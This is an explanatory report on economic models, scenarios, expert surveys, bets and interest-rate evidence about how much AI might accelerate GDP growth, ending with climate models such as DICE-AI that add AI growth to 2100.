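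In *GATE*, the returns to research on chips are about 16 times Bloom's estimate for the whole economy. The model applies this figure only to chips and has a separate rate for software. TFP in the rest of the economy stays constant, so AI does not speed up research in fields such as medicine or materials. *GATE* explains that including this feedback would often send output toward infinity, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. The model's fast growth therefore comes mainly from the rapid increase in digital workers. In models of this kind, growth usually levels off once AI has automated everything.

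Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) reported that, while automation is under way, growth is 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3 percent, or about 6 to 60 percent a year. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI has automated about 50 to 70 percent of them.

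The formula for a one-time jump helps explain why partial automation has such a large effect. If digital workers become abundant in 30 percent of tasks and people move to the other 70 percent, the economy's effective labor rises about 2.5-fold at the default elasticity. If people cannot move, it rises about 1.7-fold. Either increase within a few years would produce very fast growth, even though people would still do most tasks.

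### What Epoch AI's researchers revised

With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely, and the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were just as skeptical. Potlogea and Ho therefore focus on three optional settings that slow the model down:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it.
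- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers cannot move to other tasks when AI takes over their own.

With all three changes included, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho had expected the changes to matter more, so they became more confident that AI could greatly accelerate growth.

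That is good evidence that the result does not depend on the three assumptions varied across the runs. But AI eventually automates every task in all these runs, even the one in which investors doubt that it will. The model also assumes that digital workers can replace people in physical jobs without robots and that AI developers never run short of training data. If machine workers turn out to be expensive because they need bodies, none of the three settings would show it. On the other hand, keeping TFP constant probably makes the modeled growth too slow, especially near full automation.

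In the model, the planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly 24 percent of world output. If investors are uncertain and developers capture less of the benefit, the share falls to about 15 percent, which is still far more than actual investment. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was worth $500 billion.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations for the gap. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, may doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or may simply be too cautious. The model may also leave out something important that investors can see. They cannot tell which explanation matters most, but they treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. It could equally be evidence that the model overstates the return on investment.

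Epoch AI advises using the model to understand how automation might affect growth, and not treating its numbers as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho draw a similarly limited conclusion, that it is hard to defend a probability of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

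## The Anthropic Institute scenarios and the case against double-digit growth

The models in the previous section produce explosive growth by assuming that machines do nearly all human work. In September 2026, economists at the AI company Anthropic published projections to 2030 from a model in which people keep every physical job. Under its most extreme assumptions, growth still reaches 15 percent a year. In the same month, Moll and Imas argued that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years is very unlikely. The two groups use much the same economics but differ over how quickly AI will spread and how much the work it cannot do will hold back the rest of the economy.

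### From AI capability to GDP

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides American workers into two groups. About 62.4 percent work in cognitive occupations, the paper's term for management, professional, sales and office jobs. In the paper's scenarios, AI affects only the tasks in these jobs, while electricians, cooks, drivers and everyone else work as before.

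Three numbers describe the progress of AI. The first, m, is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, with each task weighted by what employers pay for it. The second, d, is how often people actually use AI when one of those tasks comes up. The third, a, is the productivity gain each time, measured in logarithms, so that 0.45 means a gain of 57 percent. The resulting gain in TFP is roughly:

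TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is labor's share of national income. If AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, people use it 40 percent of the time, and the gain is 0.45, TFP rises by about 3.2 percent.

Other economists have used similar formulas and reached very different answers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. Acemoglu multiplies 20 percent of GDP exposed to AI by 23 percent worth automating, a 27 percent cost saving and a labor share of 53.5 percent, which gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent for the same inputs and get 6.8 percent. The results differ by a factor of ten, although no input differs by more than a factor of three.

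GDP rises by more than TFP because automated tasks need computers and other capital. Automation raises the return on capital, which attracts investment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in this return.

Wages and unemployment depend on whether AI replaces workers or assists them. When AI takes over a task, the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital, and employers want fewer cognitive workers. Cognitive wages then fall toward the level at which all of those workers would have jobs, but only half of the gap closes each year. In the meantime, employers lay off workers, some of whom look for jobs in other occupations. In normal times, their search there is 17 percent as effective as in their own group, and in the extreme scenario it is 4 percent as effective.

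### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's public guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, gives GDP in trillions of 2025 dollars. The figure for an economy without AI comes from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), an Axios report on the scenarios.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
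| How often people use it for them | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces workers | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | $33.6 trillion | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
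| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's work (50 percent times 60 percent), or almost half of today's cognitive work. TFP is 13 percent higher than without AI and the capital stock is 56 percent larger, which together make GDP 32 percent higher. Capital owners receive nearly all of the gain. Workers as a group earn about what they would have without AI, but much income shifts from office workers to manual workers.

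That scenario requires AI's share of the economy's work to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for those tasks about 10 percent of the time, so it performed about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. AI would also have to create no new tasks for people, although in recent decades about one new task has appeared for every two that machines took over. Anthropic adds that the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

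Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults what they expect of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median growth result was 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop their scenarios at 2030. They also leave out recessions, financial crises, political reactions and catastrophes caused by AI.

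The model also omits any way for research to make AI better at automating work. A richer economy in the model spends more on research and so has more ideas, but even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer told them they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

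The results also depend on how easily capital can expand. The extreme scenario assumes that capital grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its earnings, which gives a GDP gain of 32 percent. If capital grows by only 1 percent instead, the gain falls to 21 percent. If investors supply unlimited capital at an unchanged return, it rises to 43 percent. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what AI was already doing.

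### The argument against double-digit growth

Moll was one of those reviewers. He and Imas point out that even Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. They nevertheless call themselves extremely bullish on AI and say that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They also do not think economic theory rules out explosive growth. An undergraduate growth model will produce it once machines replace labor, for the reasons given in the previous section.

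Their claim covers only the next 10 to 15 years, to about 2041. They decline to argue about the economy of 2080 or 2100, so their case does not support a projection of steady growth to the end of the century. They are confident enough in the claim that Moll has bet money on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth. The first is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. Companies have to reorganize around a new technology before they benefit from it, and most have barely started. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite.

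People who expect explosive growth reply that AI need not automate everything. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that partial automation can produce a surge in growth if it happens within about ten years. Potlogea and Ho reported that growth in the *GATE* model can pass 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI performs the same share of work, but growth is 15 percent. One reason for the difference is that digital workers become abundant in *GATE*, whereas an automated task in Anthropic's scenario still costs about 45 percent of what it did before.

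The reply shows that double-digit growth doesn't strictly require automating the whole economy, but it does require automating quickly. If AI took 20 years instead of three and a half to reach 30 percent of the economy's work, the same 32 percent gain in GDP would add only about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth.

### Bottlenecks

The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. But a product's share of spending normally shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the economy comes to depend on the work that is still expensive, which becomes the bottleneck.

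The standard way to describe this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. For two tasks it is:

Y = [w₁·x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂·x₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task, with today's amounts set to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of today's spending, which add up to 1. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, and the formula then becomes much simpler:

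Y = 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂)

Suppose writing software accounts for 10 percent of spending. AI makes software nearly free, and the economy produces a thousand times as much of it. Output becomes 1 / (0.1/1,000 + 0.9), or 1.11 times its old level, and software's share of spending falls to about 0.01 percent. Further improvements in software then hardly matter, and even a million times as much software would leave output at about 1.11 times its old level.

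If the programmers find other jobs, the economy produces more of everything else, and output rises by 23 percent. With σ equal to 1, as in the production function that most official projections use, a thousandfold increase in software alone would have doubled output.

The next table shows the case where half of all tasks become free. In the middle column, the displaced workers have nothing useful to do, and in the last column, they all move to the remaining tasks.

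| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 32 times |

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Anthropic model, has published a much-quoted calculation of this kind. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones found that if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 percent. The formula gives exactly that figure when σ is 0.2 and the displaced workers do not move to other work. If they did, output would rise by about 140 percent. The calculation is correct, but it is a poor guide to the next decade or two because many of those workers would find other work in that time.

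Economists do not know σ precisely. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and the value of 0.5 comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations.

Evidence on consumer spending supports Moll and Imas more directly. In an interview-based article, Fortune (2026) describes Imas's comparison with farming, which once took up most people's working time and now employs under 2 percent of workers. Imas also cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of past shifts between sectors. As people get richer, they want different things rather than just more of whatever has become cheap. Imas expects much of the new spending to go to services that customers value partly because a person provides them. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* adds a supply-side argument that a job can survive even after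 AI has learned to do most of its tasks.

However, a bottleneck limits how far output can rise, and growth also depends on how quickly it rises. Suppose AI did all cognitive work at no cost, every displaced worker moved to a physical job and capital were plentiful. Under the Anthropic model's equations, output would then be about seven times its level without AI. That adds about 7 percent a year to growth if the rise takes 30 years, and 14 percent if it takes 15. With σ at 0.2, output rises only 3.4-fold, which adds 8.5 percent a year over 15 years.

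Bottlenecks alone therefore do not rule out double-digit growth by 2041, even without robots, but they would keep it from lasting very long unless machines also took over the remaining work. That is why the dispute depends so much on robots and on how much people will pay for a human teacher, nurse or cook when a machine could do the job.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) looked for bottlenecks in the historical record. They call these bottlenecks weak links, because a product with one bad part may be worth little however good the other parts are. Using data on major sectors of the US economy, they estimated how much past growth came from machines taking over tasks and how much came from improvements in the machines and workers already doing them.

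They found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. The main benefit of automating a task is that the task moves from a slowly improving worker to a quickly improving machine. Automating a task may therefore bring little gain at first but a large gain after 20 years.

Their projections for AI are correspondingly slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their model, which is built around bottlenecks, AI makes output 4 percent higher by 2040, or about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and that a growth explosion might still become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks weak links account for most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers.

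Jones and Tonetti mark their draft as preliminary. In slides from January 2026, they describe the step from past to future as speculation and name one key assumption, that the tasks businesses automate next are, on average, those with the highest labor costs.

Their history of automation also helps explain how automation could continue for two centuries without causing explosive growth. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year and displaced workers move on to other tasks, the formula with σ at 0.5 gives steady growth of about 2 percent a year. For growth to reach 10 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 5 percent of the remaining tasks every year. A long record of slow automation can show how the 1 percent rate affects an economy, but it contains little evidence about whether AI will raise that rate to 5 percent.

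### Buyers, cyberattacks and research

Moll and Imas's third assumption is that someone buys the extra output and that companies invest to produce it. This could fail in the extreme Anthropic scenario, where total labor income barely changes while capital income is 81 percent higher than without AI. If the owners of capital saved the extra income and companies saw no reason to invest it, much of the new capacity would go unused.

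The usual reply is that investment is a form of demand, and fast growth needs a lot of it. There are signs of such investment. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model that infers the expected size of an AI boom from companies' current spending. In one of its milder scenarios, the AI sector grows from about 3 to 8 percent of GDP and adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, or a little over 1 percentage point a year. The catch-up economies that Besiroglu cited in Asterisk as precedents for double-digit growth also found customers, but they could sell abroad, and their workers' pay was rising. If every rich country had an AI boom at once, companies would have to find their buyers at home.

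The fourth assumption is that cyberattacks carried out with AI do not destroy much of the gain. The objection to this assumption looks like the weakest of the five, at least for growth over several years. Attacks that cost 5 percent of GDP every year would lower growth only in the first year, because the loss would then stay the same share of GDP. To cut growth from 15 percent to 10 percent every year, the damage would have to increase by about another 5 percent of GDP annually. Attacks could do more harm indirectly, by making companies afraid to hand important work to AI, but that is a reason to expect slow automation.

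The fifth assumption is that AI will automate research and that technology will then improve explosively. Research has bottlenecks, however, because running experiments and clinical trials and building factories take time. AI is already contributing to research. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff review (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the use of AI in protein science and AI research. But proofs and programs need far fewer physical inputs than most of what an economy produces.

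Moll and Imas probably go too far in saying that all five assumptions must hold. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from faster research in the wider economy and no automation of physical work. Korinek and colleagues do assume rapid progress in AI itself, which implies some automation of AI research, but that is a narrower condition than explosive progress in every field.

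### The evidence so far

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed using ordinary statistics to check whether an acceleration in growth was approaching. If machines were becoming good substitutes for everything else, productivity growth would speed up, capital would grow faster than output, and capital's share of income would rise. Nordhaus applied several such tests to data from before the AI boom and concluded that a singularity was not near.

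More recent figures give a mixed result:

- Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but Carollo and colleagues attribute the pickup mostly to factors that came before generative AI. They judge AI's own effect on total productivity to be small so far.
- Capital grew only slightly faster than output in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures given in the first section, despite a boom in data centers.
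- Labor's share of income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as Brown reports, using a narrower measure than Anthropic's 60 percent. This is the direction Nordhaus's test looks for, but the decline began decades ago.

In the extreme scenario, all three signs would be unmistakable by 2030, with TFP growing by 7.3 percent a year, but they would give little warning before then. Putting the mid-2026 values into the TFP formula (0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35) gives a total gain of about 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. All three scenarios start from nearly the same point and separate mainly after 2027. The lack of a visible boom in 2026 is therefore evidence against forecasts of one by now, but it hardly helps to choose among the scenarios.

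The Federal Reserve review found a similar gap between activity and results. Investment in data centers has climbed sharply and adoption is growing fast, yet most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on employment are small and mixed, with some signs of harm to early-career workers. Carollo and colleagues still think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity.

Software is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers. But writing far more code does not necessarily produce far more finished software. Suppose AI triples the amount of code programmers write, and coding was originally a third of the work of releasing software. With σ at 0.5, the bottleneck formula gives only about 29 percent more releases. The rest of the work is design, testing, review and deciding what to build, all of which AI may also learn to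 do.

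## What economists, forecasters and bettors expect

Economic data from 2026 fit both the slow and the fast scenarios, so expectations about growth still rest mostly on judgment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 survey, is the most detailed record of expert judgment. The median economist in the survey expects US growth of 2.5 percent a year, and only about 3.5 percent if AI can do most human work by 2030. The survey is also the source of the typical official baselines of 2.0 and 1.7 percent cited in the first section.

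### How the survey worked

The Forecasting Research Institute and economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The results group the company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts".

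The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and used answers from 121. The survey took about eight hours on average, which may explain why so few finished it. The economists who replied were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting their answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it cannot show whether people with strong views on AI were more likely to reply.

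Everyone divided 100 percent among three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

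AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Respondents then forecast growth, first based on their overall view of the future and then assuming each scenario in turn.

### The growth forecasts

The table gives median forecasts of average annual GDP growth over two five-year periods. The last column shows the range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

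| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 | Range with rapid AI, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The researchers summarize the experts' forecast under rapid progress as around 4 percent. The economists' overall forecast for 2025–29 is 2.5 percent, higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers compared it with. Only the White House budget office's forecast was higher, at 2.8 percent.

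Few respondents gave much weight to double-digit growth. In the economists' combined distribution, the chance that growth averages more than 10 percent a year in 2045–49 is about 1 percent overall and 5 percent if AI progresses rapidly. For AI experts, the figures are about 1 and 10 percent. As in the Christensen survey, these small probabilities depend on bell curves that the researchers fitted to each person's answers, and here each person gave only three. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have anchored respondents to those rates.

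Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of work hours in 2030, rising to 62 percent in 2050.

Economists also expected aging, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains, and shortages of chips and electricity to delay them. Some mentioned war, social unrest or people leaving work in large numbers. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. That decline alone would reduce annual growth by about half a percentage point.

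According to the institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these obstacles. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

The economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. That seems low compared with Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which AI does 30 percent of the economy's work without robots and GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. The economists assumed far more capable machines and 20 more years to use them. Slow adoption could explain modest growth in the 2030s, but it explains the 2050 forecast less well, because they expect AI to assist with most work by then.

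Forecasts from late 2026 are only a little higher. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a December poll in which macroeconomists expected growth to continue and considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession.

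### Predictions from AI companies

The best-known predictions from the AI industry are much higher, from Amodei's 10 to 15 percent growth a year to Douglas's doublings of the economy. According to Moll and Imas, Amodei and Aschenbrenner described what could happen without giving a probability, so someone could agree with both and still have a median forecast of 4 percent. Douglas went further and advised planning for doublings, advice that Elon Musk endorsed.

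Moll and Imas suspect that such people extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, or that motivated reasoning or the elegance of growth theory sways them. The industry's most prominent voices do not seem typical of people who work on AI. Even assuming rapid progress, the AI experts in the survey had a median forecast of 5.3 percent for the late 2040s, though only about half of them worked at AI companies.

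Cunningham collected 14 estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's *GATE* model. Both of these come from models in which AI eventually automates all work. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation takes 20 years and wages fall by about 85 percent.

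Not everyone who built the *GATE* model treats its figure as a forecast. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, its lead author, as saying he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Many of the low estimates also share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Acemoglu, the IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all assume that automation will pay off for 23 percent of the tasks AI could do. The European Central Bank's estimate uses Acemoglu's method. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity assumption partly from Goldman Sachs. If the 23 percent figure is too low, several of these estimates are too low as well.

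### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded that economists and AI insiders disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly businesses will adopt it or how well it can replace human work. The 14 published estimates fit this explanation, since the high ones assume full automation and the low ones assume AI will affect a limited set of tasks.

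The survey is a good test of Cunningham's claim because all respondents had to assume the same progress in AI. Economists who assumed rapid progress forecast 3.5 percent, but if the claim were right, their forecast should have been close to what the insiders predict. Economists and AI experts also had similar views on AI itself. Both groups gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of just over 60 percent.

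The researchers found that most of the total variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow within a given AI scenario explained 16.1 percent, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was explained 0.3 percent.

A rough calculation shows why the first number is so small. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between 7 and 20 percent, and they thought it would raise growth by about 1 percentage point, so moving from 7 to 20 percent changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. When they all assumed rapid progress, though, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

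In another panel survey, from February 2026, respondents thought rapid AI progress was more likely than those in the main survey did, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

Cunningham's explanation does not hold for the economists in the survey. It may be partly right about the most optimistic insiders, who may imagine AI well beyond the rapid scenario. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions tended to assume faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about robotics.

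Debate did not bring the two sides closer in a 2022 tournament described in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. At first the median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent. The two groups then read each other's arguments and were rewarded for predicting what the other group would say. Afterward, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25 percent.

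The institute then had 22 people with opposing views spend 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarize the other side's case to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. Asterisk argues that the arguments on both sides are weak. Growth models can produce ordinary or explosive growth depending on the assumptions, so people fall back on their prior beliefs.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

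In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, made in August 2026, five people staked money on whether, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will have risen by at least 15 percent within a year. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it will, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each on the same side. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 that it won't.

To win, the fast-growth side needs a quarter in which output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Anthropic's extreme scenario would only just meet the condition, because its 15.4 percent GDP growth is about 15.1 percent per person if the population grows by 0.3 percent a year.

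The bet may have grown since then. In November, EconoTimes reported that Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll's.

The odds are four to one, and the agreement gives the implied probability of fast growth as 20 percent. At that probability, a bettor who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even on average. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, so the 20 percent reflects odds both sides could accept rather than either side's estimate.

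The fast-growth side gets paid only if the country has suddenly become much richer, when an extra dollar may matter less. If winners valued a dollar half as much then, they would need a one-in-three chance of winning to break even. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, which may weaken this effect. The payments are adjusted for inflation but earn no interest, and no third party holds the money, so the winners depend on the losers to pay. Some bettors may take part for the publicity or to show that they mean what they say.

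Even so, a bet makes people state their claims precisely enough to be proved wrong. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) treats the bet as a sincere disagreement and sides with Moll. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave only a 2.5 percent chance to 15 percent world growth at any time this century, and someone who shared that view would find Moll's side very attractive.

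Other bets are harder to compare because they cover different outcomes. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan risks $5,000 against Karnofsky's $1,000. Karnofsky wins if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. He breaks even if his chance of winning is about 17 percent, but that chance includes catastrophe as well as a boom, and output would quadruple in 20 years with growth of only about 7 percent a year. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that is closer to the definition of explosive growth. Barnett can win if world output rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak by January 2043.

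### What interest rates imply

Far more money is at stake in the bond market. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and companies want to borrow to build new capacity. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Low long-term rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon. Halperin discusses the argument in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*.

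A standard formula for the effect of growth is:

r = i + θ·g

Here r is the real interest rate, i is how impatient people are to spend, and g is expected growth in consumption per person. The number θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If i is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

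Interest rates in 2026 are far below that level. Based on CBO's figures for federal interest and debt, the government pays an average of about 3.3 percent before adjusting for inflation. This average includes old bonds sold at lower rates, and new bonds can pay more, but investors confident of explosive growth would demand far more than new bonds pay.

However, rates are a much weaker guide to whether investors see explosive growth as a serious possibility. With the same values of i and θ, a 30-year bond would have a real rate of 3 percent if savers were sure that growth would stay at 2 percent a year. If they were certain that the period would include one decade of 30 percent annual growth, the rate would be nearly 12 percent. If they thought that decade had a one-in-five chance of happening, the rate would be only about 3.7 percent. It would rise so little because the bond pays the same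 amount either way, and savers value that money most if the fast decade never comes and they are not rich.

A difference of 0.7 percentage points is easy to miss because many other things move interest rates. In NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), which polled 151 business economists in September, nearly half said monetary policy was too loose, and nearly 95 percent did not expect inflation to return to 2 percent before the second half of 2027. Respondents also ranked reducing the budget deficit as the top policy priority. Inflation and government borrowing could both push rates up even if views about AI did not change.

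AI could also push interest rates down if its benefits went mostly to the owners of capital, because workers who expected to lose their jobs would have good reason to save more, even if GDP was about to soar. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that people share in the growth they expect.

Investors could also be wrong. Anyone who thinks so can borrow at today's rates or bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before growth arrives. People who have examined the argument closely still disagree about it. One host of Empiricrafting's economics podcast had accepted Halperin's case, while the other had not been persuaded.

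## Climate and demographic models that add AI growth to 2100

Two studies from 2026 add AI to mainstream models that run to 2100, one modelling the climate and the other population and public finances. They examine how growth from AI would affect the climate and the balance between countries. Forecasts, bets and bond prices show how much growth people expect from AI, but not these effects. In both studies, world economic growth stays far below double digits, even with the most powerful AI considered.

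### How DICE works

The Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE) is the most widely used integrated assessment model. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes its latest version. DICE treats the world as a single economy with the production function from the first section and a capital exponent of 0.3. Production releases carbon, which warms the planet, and the warming destroys a share of output equal to 0.003467 × T², where T is the warming in degrees Celsius since 1765. The loss is 3.1 percent of output at 3°C and 7 percent at 4.5°C. For each five-year period, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest and how far to cut emissions.

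The DICE modelers set the paths of population, productivity and carbon released per dollar of output in advance. For productivity, they drew on projections by Müller, Christensen, Rennert and their colleagues, so DICE starts from the same steady growth. In the model, warming reaches 3.6°C in 2100 if current climate policies continue.

Growth also affects warming in the En-ROADS climate simulator. In 2023, its developers added economic damage from warming to the model, which slows growth and reduces energy demand. This lowered projected warming in 2100 by 0.26°C, according to Climate Interactive's *En‑ROADS June 2023* (2023).

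### What DICE-AI adds

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, give DICE a separate AI sector with its own capital and 0.3 percent of the world's workers. They call the result DICE-AI. The sector's output raises productivity growth in the rest of the economy:

TFP growth = preset growth + θ × (extra AI output) × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of TFP, θ sets the strength of the effect, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Extra AI output is the amount beyond what ordinary DICE implies.

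AI also raises the capital exponent, because machines take over tasks from workers. AI capital starts out releasing more carbon per dollar than other capital, though it gets cleaner faster until 2050. But uses of AI such as running power grids better can cut the whole economy's emissions by up to 10 percent at no cost. AI also helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings, and can eventually prevent up to 42 percent of the damage from warming.

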